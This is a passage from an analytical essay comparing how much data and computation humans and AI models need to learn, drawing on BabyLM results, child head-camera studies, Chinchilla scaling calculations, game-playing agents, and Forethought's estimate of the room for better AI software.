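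One reply to the argument from blindness is that touch and movement remain, though how much data they provide is unknown. An amateur estimate, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, attributes 96% of the sensory stream to vision, 3% to touch and 0.1% to hearing, but a commenter disputes its method of counting receptors. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses together might provide as much data as the optic nerves. On that guess, a blind 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as the text corpus contains. On Byrnes's recollection, the child has received about a seventh as much as the corpus contains. Both amounts are far larger than the 5×10^8 bits in the child's words, so blind people learn from much more than words.

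Another reply is that blind people learn through language what others have learned by sight. A blind child hears that bananas are yellow and that mountains look blue from far away. This explains how blind people know so much about the visible world, but it can't explain why they need so few words. A language model also learns from what sighted people have written, yet it gets 300,000 times as many words.

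Blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require LeCun's 10^15 bytes of visual data. Sighted children may still learn useful things from that data, including things they could have learned in other ways. Blind toddlers' late start with words suggests that sight speeds up early word learning. But the amount of visual data can't be the main reason people need fewer words than a model, since blind people hear about as many words as sighted people do. The remaining candidates are the other senses, inherited priors and a better learning rule.

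### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers can remove the difference in word counts by giving a model as few words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard 100-million-word corpus, which has 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, and the rest mostly from a simplified Wikipedia and recorded conversations. A model may go through its data at most ten times. The organisers introduced this limit because children don't hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and because more repetition had helped teams with more computing power.

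These models learn grammar well. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on this test. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models from the 2024 competition had also learned various grammatical constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

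They learn much less about the world. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), an entry in the 2026 competition, tested models that learn how to split words into tokens during training. The table compares the better of its two models with the competition's GPT-2 baseline, both trained on 100 million words.

| What the test measures | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
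| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Which objects are in which box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

A 12-year-old who has heard as many words can easily keep track of what is in a few boxes, but the child has also put things into boxes and taken them out. We would expect this pattern of scores if people learn grammar mainly from words and learn about objects mainly from other sources, though a better algorithm might also get more knowledge out of the same text.

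Charpentier and colleagues also found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the competition's limit. In-context learning is the ability closest to Frank's example of a child learning a board game.

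More words help these models. The average score of one baseline, GPT-BERT, on language tasks rose from 57.3 with 10 million words to 63.0 with 100 million. Better algorithms have also helped. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first competition's winners outperformed Llama 2 on its tests, although Llama 2 was trained on vastly more text. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and none of the new 100-million-word entries in 2025 beat it on language tasks; the winner scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the best new entry scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT. Only four teams entered the 100-million-word track, so this isn't much evidence that such methods have reached a limit.

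Adding pictures has not helped so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baselines, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. But the standard images are captioned photographs, which are a poor substitute for what a child sees. The 2026 competition adds Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

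### Models that see through a child's eyes

For a more realistic visual stream, researchers use SAYCam, a set of head-camera recordings from three small children. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that it contains 472 hours of video. Each child wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and 194 of those hours come from a child known as S.

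In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of S's video and transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned similar internal representations for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment. When given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The network had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, so a fairly general learning rule can connect some words to things using a small part of one child's experience.

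By LeCun's figure of 4,000 waking hours a year, S was awake for about 8,000 hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months, so 61 hours is less than 1% of what the child saw. The network made up for this by repetition. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier models went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times. About 130 passes add up to as many hours of video as the child was awake. Jiang and colleagues' own system goes through the video once, in chronological order, and stores past moments for further training. It performed better than other systems that learn from a continuous stream, and came much closer than they did to the performance of a model trained in the usual way.

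A child's recordings are also harder to learn from than captioned photographs, because parents often name things that are out of view or that share the frame with a dozen other objects. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, gave their model a tendency to follow whole objects from frame to frame, which raised its accuracy by 2.6 points over Vong and colleagues' network. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) discarded clips in which the speech didn't match the picture, which left 138 of 478 hours. A separately trained program judged which clips matched, so the model also benefited indirectly from that program's training data.

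These experiments test whether a network can match common nouns to pictures, which is much less than a two-year-old can do. They also leave out touch. A camera records a cup falling off a table, but not the cup's weight or the child's decision to push it.

### Choosing what to look at and being corrected

The child who pushes the cup has chosen what data to receive next. Such choices can make a few observations more useful than many. Suppose two players are trying to learn a number from 1 to 1,000. One asks "Is it above 500?" and then keeps halving the range, so she knows the number after ten questions. The other can only listen while a stranger guesses numbers at random, without repeats, asking questions such as "Is it 417?" He needs to hear about 500 answers on average. Each answer is a single yes or no, so he receives about 50 times as many raw bits to learn the same thing.

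Children behave more like the first player when they point at things, pick them up and ask what they are called. They also get corrected when they make mistakes. A child who calls a goat a dog learns from one correction where the two words differ, while a model in pretraining is trained on text that people wrote for other purposes. A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes this point and expects AI training to shift towards the model's own attempts. That shift has begun with reinforcement learning, but Patel notes that developers have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

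The 2025 BabyLM competition tested correction directly. In the organisers' own system, a small student model continued a piece of text and a larger teacher model rewrote the continuation to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then learned from the corrected version and learned to prefer it to its own. It scored 54.1 on language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a similar model that had only read the 100-million-word corpus. The best entry, in which a teacher graded the student's stories, scored 54.4. On measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's, the corrected student scored 20.4 and the model that had only read the corpus scored 17.1.

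Corrections of this kind have therefore not yet reduced the number of words a model needs. However, the students couldn't ask questions, and the organisers' student continued randomly chosen passages, so it couldn't concentrate on what it didn't understand. The word limit also understates the data behind these results, because the organisers' teacher was a Llama 3.1 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A child's parents can give good enough corrections after hearing and reading a few hundred million words at most.

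## Learning from less data versus learning with less computation

A model can sometimes learn as well from less text by training on it repeatedly, but this can take more computation. Suppose two networks, each with a billion parameters, make equally many errors on the same test. One was trained on 10 billion tokens once, and the other on 3 billion tokens four times, for a total of 12 billion tokens processed. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token processed, so the first network used about 6×10^19 FLOP and the second about 7.2×10^19. The second network is more than three times as sample-efficient but slightly less compute-efficient. Which one a developer would prefer depends on whether they are short of text or chips.

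### Paying for data with computation

Developers can do roughly what the example describes by training a network on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that about four passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over four times as much text. After that, the network learns less from each pass. Eventually it starts memorising its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which researchers call overfitting.

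Developers can also have a model write new training text based on existing text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce one document from a related one, then used its output as extra training text. Their final models, with up to 6 billion parameters, improved by up to 60% as much as a model given 20 times as much real text. The method required extra computation to find related documents and to train and run the model that generated the text.

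Some methods save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no language, before training it on ordinary text. It then learned from the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network without this preparation, and it did better than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The grid patterns seem to have given it a useful prior, a tendency to infer a hidden rule and apply it.

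### The 2026 exchange

An exchange in mid-2026 concerned how much of the human advantage such methods could explain. In his LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, which recalculated LeCun's figures, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people start with better priors and have much larger networks. Developers have also had little reason to save data while the internet supplied plenty. He thinks known methods could close much of the remaining gap, but that most of them would use more computation.

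Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, came to nearly the opposite view. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks AI has improved mainly because developers have collected more and better data, and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The essay, dated 8 June and also published as *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doesn't mention Knoche, but a reader recommended it to Knoche as a counter-argument.

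One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy training tricks that way. The short lag is suggestive, but training tricks also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, so it doesn't show whether data or training tricks matter more.

Byrnes replied in the comments under Knoche's essay that he believes the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing networks, in a sense that matters for AI forecasts, though he agrees that the comparison is hard to make precise. He also objected that Knoche had misread his best-known example, a teenager learning to drive.

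### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while others say 30. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. If the cars averaged 30 miles per hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

Knoche replies that a teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel answers that even if we count 16 years of experience, the companies have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. The table includes a check of this ratio, based on LeCun's estimate of 4,000 waking hours a year.

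| What counts as the teenager's data | Hours | Waymo's hours ÷ teenager's | Tesla's hours ÷ teenager's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice | 20 | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Practice and 16 years of waking life | 64,000 | 100 | 5,200 |

Patel's range fits Tesla, but for Waymo the ratio is only about a hundred. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio to a thousand or more if we counted them as data. But fleet mileage measures how widely a company has deployed its cars, not how many of those miles it trained on or how few would have been enough. Teenagers and self-driving cars also don't reach the same standard. New teenage drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced ones, and a company can't sell a self-driving car that crashes as often as they do.

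Knoche thinks the main obstacle is the size of the network that fits in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If a synapse counts as one parameter, which it may not, the brain, with 150 trillion synapses, is almost 5,000 times as large. A network that is too small might need many more miles of driving data to reach the same reliability, or might never reach it. Nobody has published a scaling law for driving that would test this.

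Byrnes argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours with little instruction. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He rejects the replies that such a system would be too big for a car or cost too much to train. He agrees that comparing 30 hours with a fleet's mileage is unfair, and says he never meant to make that comparison.

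Knoche considers both replies reasonable. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of nonstop driving is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times as long as a teenager practices driving, but about a quarter of the time a teenager has been awake.

Byrnes's version is the better test because it gives both learners similar experience. But nobody has run it, and a company that wants to sell cars has little reason to start by training a general learner for 18 simulated years. If such a learner failed, the cause might be a worse inherited prior rather than a worse learning rule.

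### What unlimited parameters would save

Knoche's argument about size also applies to language. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain may be larger than any of today's models. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters of a leading model, a 20-fold difference. He then uses a scaling law to show that even a model of unlimited size would close little of the gap in data efficiency.

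The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law after one of the models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

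The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developer chose the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation:

1. Computation is proportional to N × D, so a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data.
2. That change lowers the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. At the best choice the gain and the loss cancel out, so a × size term = b × data term.
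3. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. Unlimited parameters would reduce it to zero.
4. The developer could then use less data until the data term was 1 + b/a times its old value, which brings the loss back to where it started.
5. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the factor is 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit and corrected it to about a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which gives 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore roughly right. The same method gives the savings for models of limited size:

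| Parameters compared with the compute-optimal model | Data saved, 2022 constants | Data saved, 2024 constants | Extra computation, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 100 times as many | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 1,000 times as many | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 160-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | Unlimited |

The first tenfold increase in model size saves a lot of data for little extra computation, but later tenfold increases save much less data and require much more computation. A 20-fold increase in size, the difference Patel gives between a leading model and the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of about four. But a recent model reads 300,000 times as many words as a child hears.

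The calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but many current models are not compute-optimal. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want a model that takes little compute to run now use up to 2,000. A model trained at that ratio is a hundredth of the compute-optimal size for its data, so its size term is much larger, and the same formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 150 to 300. The model would still need at least a thousand times as much data as the child.

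The formula also holds the loss fixed, but the child and the model don't have the same loss. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most other things. Loss doesn't measure how well a network reasons, so we can't use the law to work out how much data a network needs to reason as well as a child.

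### Whether the law covers other recipes

Gwern suspects that the brain generalises well because it is so large relative to the data it receives. He proposes training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps on small, varied datasets, with settings that discourage memorisation. Nobody has tested this at the scale he describes.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, cited Patel's factor of ten and noted that the idea could work only if extra parameters saved far more data than the Chinchilla law predicts. Someone, apparently Gwern, replied that the law describes only one recipe, which used old networks with settings chosen mostly by rule of thumb and aimed to save computation. A person trying to save data would train differently, so the law gives at most a loose lower bound on what is possible.

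Kim and colleagues tested how well models learn when data is limited but computation is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual methods, making more passes over the text and adding parameters both led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so makes memorisation harder. The largest models needed 30 times the usual amount. With this change, each increase in model size improved performance.

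They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The table shows how much more data the usual recipe would need to match each method.

| Method | Measured | Predicted for unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| One model with stronger weight decay | 2.09 times as much data | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble (five models of 1.4 billion parameters when measured) | 3.75 times | 5.17 times, with unlimited models too |

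The first row supports Patel in one respect, because once the researchers had fixed the overfitting, a model of unlimited size would have done only slightly better than one with 1.4 billion parameters. The second row supports Gwern, because changing the method saved data that increasing the model's size alone could not. These factors cannot be compared with the 7.1 and 8.5 from the Chinchilla law, because Kim and colleagues' baseline had already trained on its data several times.

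Saving data this way took far more computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, training them took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal recipe would use a model of 10 million parameters and about a ten-thousandth of that computation. Running the ensemble also takes five times as much computation as running one of its members. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run the model by training one small model on text from an ensemble of eight. The small model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its improvement.

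Researchers have since questioned the form of the Chinchilla law as well as its constants. Because the law adds separate terms for model size and data, it implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that larger models gained more from additional data. Using models trained on up to 300 million tokens, they fitted a formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size, then predicted the results for 400 million tokens. The Chinchilla law's typical error was about five times as large as the new formula's.

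This weakens Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of his result, because the equation itself seems to be wrong when data are scarce. But under the new formula, even an infinitely large model still has a limited benefit. The experiments also stopped at 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, far below the scale of the models Patel had in mind.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict text with some of the earlier words hidden, in addition to ordinary text, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model rewrite each document 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much data. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised this to 1.80 times. Llama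 3.1 wrote the added text, so some of the improvement may come from its much larger training data.

The largest reported savings in data come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a public benchmark that allows 100 million tokens of training data and any amount of computation. In 2026, a varied group of models trained for many passes over the data was 12.9 times as data-efficient as the benchmark's baseline.

Known methods can therefore reduce the data a model needs by about a factor of ten, at least in small experiments. Kim and colleagues expect the factor to stay about the same with more data, since their fitted curves fall at nearly equal rates. If so, these methods alone won't let a model learn from as few words as a child hears.

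### Knowledge per connection

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that AI may have a better learning rule than the brain. Almost all neural networks are trained with backpropagation, a method he helped to develop, which starts from an error in the network's output and works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. In 2023 Hinton pointed out that language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Gwern quotes his conclusion that GPT-4 may have "actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

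An invented comparison shows what this argument measures. Suppose a model knows 300 times as many facts as a person, has a hundredth of the connections and has read 100,000 times as many words:

| Measure | Model compared with person |
|---|---|
| Facts | 300 times as many |
| Facts per connection | 30,000 times as many |
| Facts per word read or heard | 330 times fewer |

The last two rows are both true of the same model, because Hinton's argument is about how much a learner can store in each connection, while the usual argument for the brain is about how much a learner gets from each word. A model trained on trillions of words with relatively few parameters has to store what it learns compactly. A person has more connections than they need and only a few decades of experience to store in them, so there was little evolutionary pressure to store facts compactly.

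The comparison also treats all 100 trillion connections as available for storing facts. Many of them help people see, move and recognise faces, abilities that a comparison with GPT-4's general knowledge doesn't measure.

Gwern supports Hinton's view with evidence that doesn't depend on the number of connections. He writes that language models can memorise whole pages of text after training on them once, which most people can't do without special techniques. Models may have seen popular passages more than once, because these appear many times on the web, but models do seem to have better verbatim memory than people. Such memory could be a disadvantage when data are scarce, since Kim and colleagues' models did better when strong weight decay made memorisation harder.

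Another argument for backpropagation is that, according to Gwern, every proposed learning rule that a real neuron might plausibly follow has performed worse or, at best, about equally well. Knoche adds that researchers designed these rules to cope with slow, noisy cells that exchange only local signals, which isn't necessary on a chip. This is a good reason to doubt that the proposed rules would improve AI, but it is weak evidence about the brain's actual rule, because nobody knows whether any of the proposals describes it.

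### Two hours of Atari

Games give a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure how much a player has practised. In one standard test, Atari 100k, an AI system gets 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 old video games. Researchers scale its score so that 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of a human tester who practised for about the same time.

Wang and colleagues (2024) developed EfficientZero V2, which learns each game from scratch. It builds a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible move, and uses those predictions to search for good moves. It also revisits its earlier experience with its latest model to learn more from the same moves. Its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, and it beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games.

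The mean is high partly because of a few lopsided wins. In Asterix, EfficientZero V2 scored about 62,000 and the tester about 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, the tester scored nearly 70,000 and EfficientZero V2 scored 100. Much of the tester's advantage in Private Eye probably came from prior knowledge, as the masking experiments by Dubey and colleagues suggest.

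EfficientZero V2's results are the best evidence that a machine can match human sample efficiency in some tasks without a human prior. But they come from small games, and many of the games it won depend on quick reactions and give frequent rewards.

The system uses a great deal of computation for every real move. Suppose an agent of this type simulates 16 possible continuations before each move, then trains on 256 stored moments afterward, simulating 16 continuations for each. One real move then requires 16 + 256 × 16, or about 4,100, simulated continuations, plus the training itself. Over 100,000 moves, that comes to about 410 million simulated continuations. An agent that chose each move directly from the screen would run its network 100,000 times.

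This may not be more computation than a person's brain uses. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 7×10^18 FLOP in two hours, which would take 20 hours on a chip delivering 10^14 FLOP/s. An agent that trained in less time on such a chip would have used less computation than the tester and no more data.

### Learning inside a simulation

Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), relies even more on imagined experience. The researchers trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build. They then trained an agent inside that model, never in the real game, and it learned to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. Earlier systems used about a hundred times as much data and did less well.

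When trained on 2,500 hours of video with the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours, the world model could predict the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had the key presses for all 2,500.

The agent made no real moves in training, so its computation per real interaction has no finite value. All the computation went into learning to predict recorded play and practising inside those predictions. The 2,500 hours of recorded play were also real experience, although it was other players who had it. A new human player would find diamonds in far fewer hours but, as in the driving case, would bring years of experience of the physical world.

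Byrnes doubts that results like these tell us much about human sample efficiency. He imagines someone showing that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, needed an outside simulator for only 100 of its 40 million games and could have imagined the rest. He would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learned. He adds that people mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings when they replay an event or play chess in their heads, so imagined experience takes the place of real experience instead of adding to it.

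The arithmetic supports Byrnes if imagination is slow. A person who played one game a minute in their head, without sleeping, would need 76 years to play 40 million games. But some mental replay is fast. When rats rest, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeat the activity of a recent run many times faster than the animal ran it. One commenter asked Byrnes whether people might also run simulations unconsciously, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real life, but he didn't find this plausible. Fast, unconscious simulation would mean that people, too, use extra computation to learn from less data. If imagination is slow, more of their sample efficiency would have to come from the learning rule or the prior.

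Dreamer 4's method of training on imagined experience is useful to a developer who can't get more data, whether or not brains do anything similar. Imagined driving doesn't injure anyone, and imagined games are easy to produce.

### Learning within a prompt

A trained language model can also learn a skill from very little data through in-context learning, which does not change its parameters. If a user includes the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool in the prompt, the model can often use the tool correctly at once. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in a similar way.

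A language model that picks up a skill from text it reads is learning by Chollet's definition, because it acquires the skill from experience. Some researchers have proposed that the model's internal steps carry out something close to training while it reads, though others dispute this. The main reason to treat this kind of learning separately is that the model loses the skill once the text is gone. A person who has read a manual still remembers part of it the next week, while the model has to read it again or use saved notes.

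The choice between the two kinds of learning again depends on computation. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. For a model with a trillion parameters and a manual of 10,000 tokens, one reading takes 2×10^16 FLOP and one training pass takes 6×10^16. If the model needs 100 passes before it can use the manual reliably from memory, training uses as much computation as 300 readings. Putting the manual in the prompt therefore takes less computation for a user who needs it five times, but a company whose customers need it every day would do better to train the model or store the results of the first reading.

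Language models can learn within a prompt, which weakens the claim that neural networks always need huge amounts of data. But models acquire this ability robustly only after pretraining on far more words than a child hears. Learning within a prompt therefore shows how efficiently a model learns once it has acquired a good prior, just as a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice show how efficiently a person learns with one.

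### New skills after pretraining

Patel's best argument is that even after a model has acquired that prior, it needs more data than an educated adult to learn one more skill. If pretraining on trillions of tokens makes up for what evolution and childhood gave people, the two should need similar amounts. Patel writes that an adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI models do.

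He cites the industry that supplies training examples as evidence. Companies such as Mercor and Surge hire people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic legal filings and write market research, and to provide explanations and marking schemes with them. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

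This spending shows that more examples make models better at particular jobs, but it doesn't show how many examples a model needs to match a new employee. A developer whose product will do a task millions of times may pay for thousands of examples to prevent rare mistakes. One of Knoche's readers repeated the claim about professors, and another asked whether any research supported it. Neither Patel nor the reader who repeated the claim cites a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would have to give a trained model and an educated person the same few lessons and then the same test.

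An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that part of the problem is how developers train models. The researchers took a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, trained it further on mathematical text, and measured its average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual method | 30.6% |
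| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual method | 39.2% |

The ensemble did better than a model trained on about 18 times as much mathematical text. Slightly more than half of the improvement over the usual method came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which suggests that the usual method wastes data. Patel's gap for new skills could therefore shrink considerably without a new learning rule, although the ensemble takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model.

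Even so, the efficient version needed 4 billion tokens about mathematics, or 3 billion words. That is about 15 times as many words as a 20-year-old raised in a talkative home has heard on all subjects combined, and the ensemble still got most of the problems wrong.

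## Which comparisons show room for better software

A mathematics student reads far less mathematical text than Kim and colleagues' ensemble was trained on. A difference in words or watts alone doesn't show that AI software could become much better without better chips, though people often infer this from such contrasts, and it may well be true.

### The argument from the brain

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

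1. People reach expert ability with about 10^24 FLOP.
2. A computer could run a learning algorithm as good as the brain's with about as many operations.
3. Developers can reproduce the useful priors that a brain inherits.
4. Developers can get data as suitable for learning as a person's experience.
5. AI systems trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP perform no better than human experts.

If all five are true, better software could reach the same performance with far less computation. It could need about a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

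The figure of 10^24 is very uncertain, but the argument holds even if it is far off. Across Carlsmith's range, Astra's training took between 10 and 100,000 times as much computation as an upbringing. The gap would disappear only if matching a brain took 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of that range.

Carlsmith partly assumes the second premise, because his estimate is for a computer that already has the right software. But Cannell's figures imply that a GPU would run a hundred times slower if it had to look up synapse values one by one, which could cancel most of a thousandfold saving in operations. Developers could use a different algorithm from the brain's if it learned equally well and suited their chips, but nobody knows whether there is one that needs so few operations.

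Matching the brain's inherited priors in software is a search problem. Evolution found these priors through an enormous search, and nobody can read them out of the genome. This makes the possible software improvement harder to achieve, but no smaller. Once somebody found an equally good prior, every later training run could use it.

Data raise a similar problem, because a recording of a child's experience doesn't let the learner make its own choices and mistakes. If the brain's algorithm depends on acting, developers would also have to provide robots or good simulations.

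The claim about equal performance is the weakest of the five. Astra learns unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person, and leading models can answer questions in more subjects than any expert. Part of their training computation went into this breadth, and part may have gone into making a smaller model that takes less computation to run. Nobody has measured the minimum computation needed to train a model to match one expert in one field.

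A narrower claim avoids this problem by considering only abilities that people learn and AI systems don't, despite similar experience and more computation. Byrnes gives the example of a general learner that picks up driving in 30 hours. If AI systems fail such a test, they must lack something other than computation, although the test wouldn't show how much computation the missing part would save.

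The conclusion that software could improve depends mainly on the AI and the brain performing equally well, and on an equally good algorithm existing for chips. If the AI performs better, its extra computation may have produced the extra ability, and programmers couldn't match the brain's low count of operations without a suitable algorithm. The premises about priors and data affect how soon developers could make the improvement, and the lifetime figure affects how large it could be.

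### Seven ways to beat human learning

Davidson and Houlden made the most detailed estimate of the room for better software in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a future AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers, which avoids the problem of comparing current models with people. The system could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP and that, once trained, it matches a human expert who uses the same amount of computation. On these assumptions, they estimate that its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which they widen to a range of two to six.

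This part of the estimate depends on a guess about a future training run. In its earlier note, Forethought guessed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, because GPT-4 had taken about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. That put the gap at five orders of magnitude. Outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra are about 10^27 FLOP, which would reduce the gap to three orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than a person. The table groups them by whether they improve the data, the algorithm or the coordination between several systems.

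| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain | Orders of magnitude | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Data |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Data |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Data |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Algorithm |
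| Combining and extending the best human genetic variants | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Algorithm |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Algorithm |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Coordination |

The data improvements total 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, the algorithm improvements 1.4 to 4.5, and coordination 0.5 to 1. (The rounded entries for the algorithm add up to slightly too much, because a factor of three is slightly less than half an order of magnitude.) Together they come to about 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the improvements might overlap. Adding the gap between the AI system and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

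Davidson and Houlden originally gave the upper end as 12. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher, commented that the ranges added up to 14. He also doubted that 14 was so extreme, since the cost of transistors had fallen by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. They corrected the sum but kept their cut to 10. A rerun with an upper end of 16 raised the estimated chance of fitting more than ten years of AI progress into one year from about 15% to about 25%.

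Another reason to cut the upper end is that a total of 14 is unlikely, since it requires all seven improvements to be as large as possible. A total of 4 is also unlikely, because they would all have to be as small as possible. If each improvement were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the total would be between about 6.5 and 11 nine times out of ten. This makes 10 a reasonable upper end but 4 too low a lower end.

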